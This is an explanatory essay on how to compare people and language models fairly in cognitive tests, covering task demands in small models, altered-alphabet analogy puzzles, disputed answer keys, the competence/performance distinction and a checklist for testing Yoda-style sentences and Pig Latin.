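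Hu and colleagues have the better argument about what models know. But their critics are right that the sentence pairs don't provide a comparison with people, because people were never shown any. People also can't report the probability of a sentence. The nearest human measure may be how quickly they read it.

### Why the question matters more for small models

Developmental psychologists use the term "task demand" for something in a test that is unrelated to the ability being studied but can make a child fail. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for the same effect in 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

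Researchers measured each ability in two ways, one more demanding than the other. For grammar, the more demanding way was to ask the model which of two sentences was more correct, and the less demanding way was to compare the probabilities it gave them. For reasoning, the model either had to write the answer or only had to give the right answer a higher probability than a wrong one. In one reasoning puzzle, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but $3 comes to mind first.

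If *e* is a model's accuracy on the undemanding version and *h* its accuracy on the demanding one, the gap is:

gap = log[*e* ÷ (1 − *e*)] − log[*h* ÷ (1 − *h*)]

On this scale, going from 50% to 60% counts about as much as going from 90% to 93%, so the gap doesn't shrink just because a good model has little room to improve. For word prediction, where there was no accuracy to compare, Hu and Frank used the difference in log probability.

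The gap was smaller in larger models, and this trend was statistically significant in three of the four kinds of task, all except puzzles like the one about the coat. Hu and Frank also followed one model, OLMo, through its training, and its abilities appeared earlier on the undemanding tests. A small model that fails a question may therefore be more capable than its score suggests, and comparing it with a large model can exaggerate the difference between them.

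All 13 were base models. Current chatbots have been trained extensively to answer questions, so this excuse is much weaker for them.

Whether a demand is irrelevant also depends on the claim being tested. In a test of whether a model understands Pig Latin, making it write Pig Latin adds an irrelevant demand, because it could understand every word and still misplace a letter when writing. The same task is relevant if the claim is that the model can speak Pig Latin.

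### Altered alphabets and room to work

Room to work is central to the dispute over letter puzzles in scrambled alphabets. Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 matched or beat students at the ordinary puzzles. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, then tried the puzzles with the alphabet in a different order, and GPT-3 did worse. They used people only to confirm that the new puzzles were solvable, not to set a standard for the model.

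Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared people with GPT-3 and GPT-4 on analogy puzzles that used altered alphabets. They rearranged 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols. On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75.4%, GPT-3 48.8% and GPT-4 45.2%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got worse as the alphabets became stranger. On puzzles with three extra complications, such as reversed order or doubled letters, people and models all scored low, with people at 26.0% and GPT-4 at 19.5%.

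The people and the models worked under different conditions. The people first solved an example and saw its solution, then had 20 to 30 minutes for 14 puzzles. The models got no example and had to answer immediately. Lewis and Mitchell chose this setup because they were checking a claim about models that answer simple prompts without help, and they left chains of thought and reasoning models for later work.

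Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, tested their explanation that counting was the real obstacle for GPT-4. They let it write and run code, which it used only to look up positions in the alphabet. With this help, its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from people's. By their count of its errors, it solved 67% of the puzzles that moved one place along the alphabet and 50% of those that moved two.

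GPT-4 solved only one of ten puzzles of one type, and that was the only one where it used code to check how far apart the letters were. Nearly half of all its mistakes followed a different rule that also fitted the example, such as swapping the second and fourth letters instead of sorting the letters. The proportion was similar for people's mistakes in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

But when Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 use code, they also let it write out its reasoning, whereas without code it had to give only the answer. Their experiment shows that GPT-4 needed to do intermediate work before answering, but it doesn't establish that counting was the only such work it needed to do.

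Lewis and Mitchell have some evidence that counting does not fully explain the results. Their models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in the altered alphabet. They also ran a test without an alphabet, in which the solver fills the empty cell in a grid of digits. In the original version, the empty cell was always the last one. When Lewis and Mitchell moved it elsewhere, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people scored 71.5% on the original version and 77.1% on the new one. GPT-4 could still locate the empty cell in all nine positions. Its accuracy probably fell because the answer is a natural continuation of the text only when the empty cell comes last. If so, the original format helped the models, which partly explains their lead over people on it.

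Sometimes the test limits people rather than models. In the study of seven hard sentence structures by Amouyal and colleagues, people had to read at a fixed pace and answer quickly, while the models had no such limits. Lewis and Mitchell's puzzles put the models at a disadvantage instead. Neither study shows how people and models would compare if both could write out their working or if neither could.

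### When people get the worse of it

A volunteer who has never seen rot-13 has to learn it from two lines of instructions, while a language model may have read thousands of pages about it. A regular on a puzzle forum would be a fairer comparison than a random adult. The model can have this advantage even if it has never seen the test. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* distinguishes two ways benchmark scores can make a model look more capable than it is. The questions may have been in its training text, or it may have read something similar enough to work out an answer from that, which the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval.

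An answer key can also be unfair to people. In the grammar dispute, 43% of participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the researchers had labeled ungrammatical. Some accepted "themselves" for one person, as many English speakers now do. Hu and colleagues argue that these are real differences in how people speak, not lapses of attention, but scoring against the linguists' labels counts them as errors.

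*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the mistake of scoring machines against an inflated idea of what humans can do. Someone who assumes that people understand every grammatical sentence will see any error by a model as a sign that it is unlike us, although people also make many errors when they read German object-first sentences.

Ying and colleagues had 117 people answer questions from nine well-known AI benchmarks, and on average their answers matched the official ones 69.7% of the time. On one test, about whether a remark is supportive, the figure was 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Most of these benchmarks concern matters of opinion, such as irony and morality. A question like "Who thanked whom?" should produce much less disagreement, but it is still safer to measure people's scores than to assume them.

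Whether a comparison is fair also depends on which people the model is compared with. *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople* (Qiu, Duan and Cai, 2024) compares ChatGPT with each group separately on 148 points of grammar. A comparison with linguists alone could count the model as wrong even where it agrees with ordinary speakers.

Ying and colleagues distinguish human-level models, which score as well as people, from human-like models, which also hesitate and make mistakes where people do. GPT-5 answered nearly every question about doubly nested clauses correctly, while people got most of them wrong. Even allowing for the different conditions, GPT-5's accuracy is hardly human-like, but it isn't a weakness.

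### Performance and competence

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) draws on the study of infants and animals, where researchers have long had to compare minds that can't take the same test. These researchers distinguish competence (what a creature knows) from performance (what it does).

Babies stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, so they have some grasp of gravity. Their clumsiness hides it when they drop toys without seeming to expect them to fall. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky American Sign Language instead. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. In his case, removing the obstacle made the difference between chimpanzees and children more convincing.

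Firestone offers three ways to make a comparison fairer, which he developed for image recognition but which carry over to language:

- Put human limits on the machine, as Hu and colleagues did when they restricted models to the two answers that people could give.
- Put the machine's limits on people, for example by having them decode rot-13 in their heads against the clock.
- Give each side a version of the task that suits it, such as probabilities for models and reading times for people.

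The danger in this approach is that a defender of a model could always blame a failure on another obstacle. Nim's case suggests a reasonable stopping point. If a tester names the obstacle in advance, removes it and still sees the failure, the ability is probably missing. Webb and colleagues partly met that standard by naming counting as the obstacle and showing that GPT-4's scores rose when it could use code.

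McCoy and colleagues recommend first working out what makes tasks hard for a model, given how it was trained, and only then asking whether the same things make them hard for people. They think starting with "Is this model like a person?" is a mistake because it leads researchers to use tests designed for people. A task usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so a model looks human whenever it is right, and a test built around human mistakes may miss the mistakes that only models make.

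They have done only the first half of this. They suspect that people's scores would vary less between rot-12 and rot-13, because a person can apply one explicit procedure to any shift. But they say they can't make strong claims about this without testing people in the same settings.

### A checklist for Yoda-style sentences and Pig Latin

*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* recommends giving people and machines the same items, recruiting enough people who are new to the task, and asking them how difficult they found it. For the tests in this field, a fair design would also do the following:

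1. **Write down one rule.** For Yoda, that might be "put the main verb and its object first, then the subject, then the auxiliary". For Pig Latin, say what happens to words that begin with a vowel, and whether "hour" counts as one of them.
2. **Write new sentences in which either person could be the doer.** "Thanked the pilot, the nurse has" works, and so does the same sentence with the roles swapped. Add some implausible events to see whether readers fall back on common sense.
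3. **Give both sides the same instructions and examples.** Ask people how much Pig Latin they have spoken, and report beginners and fluent speakers separately.
4. **Check the basic skills.** Have the model spell the words it will need to change. Have both sides convert one easy word, to make sure they understood the rule.
5. **Test with and without room to work.** In one condition the model answers at once and people have a short time limit and no paper. In the other the model can write out its steps and people can have a pencil and as long as they like. Don't allow code in either.
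6. **Use the same answer format.** If the question offers two names, vary which comes first. Leave the sentence on people's screens, because the model can look back at it too.
7. **Score reading and writing separately.** Count correct words as well as perfect sentences, and accept any valid reading of an ambiguous Pig Latin word.
8. **Include ordinary English, and compare the drops.** A model that scores 90% on Yoda-style sentences may still have been hurt more by the word order than people who score 80%. The number to look at is:

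   (model on ordinary English − model on Yoda) − (people on ordinary English − people on Yoda)

If a model scores 99% on sentences with the usual word order and 90% on sentences with an unusual order, while people score 85% and 80%, the model's score drops by 9 points and people's by 5. The unusual order therefore lowered the model's score slightly more, by 4 points. If either the model or people score close to 100% on both kinds of sentence, the items are too easy to show which of them the unusual order affects more.
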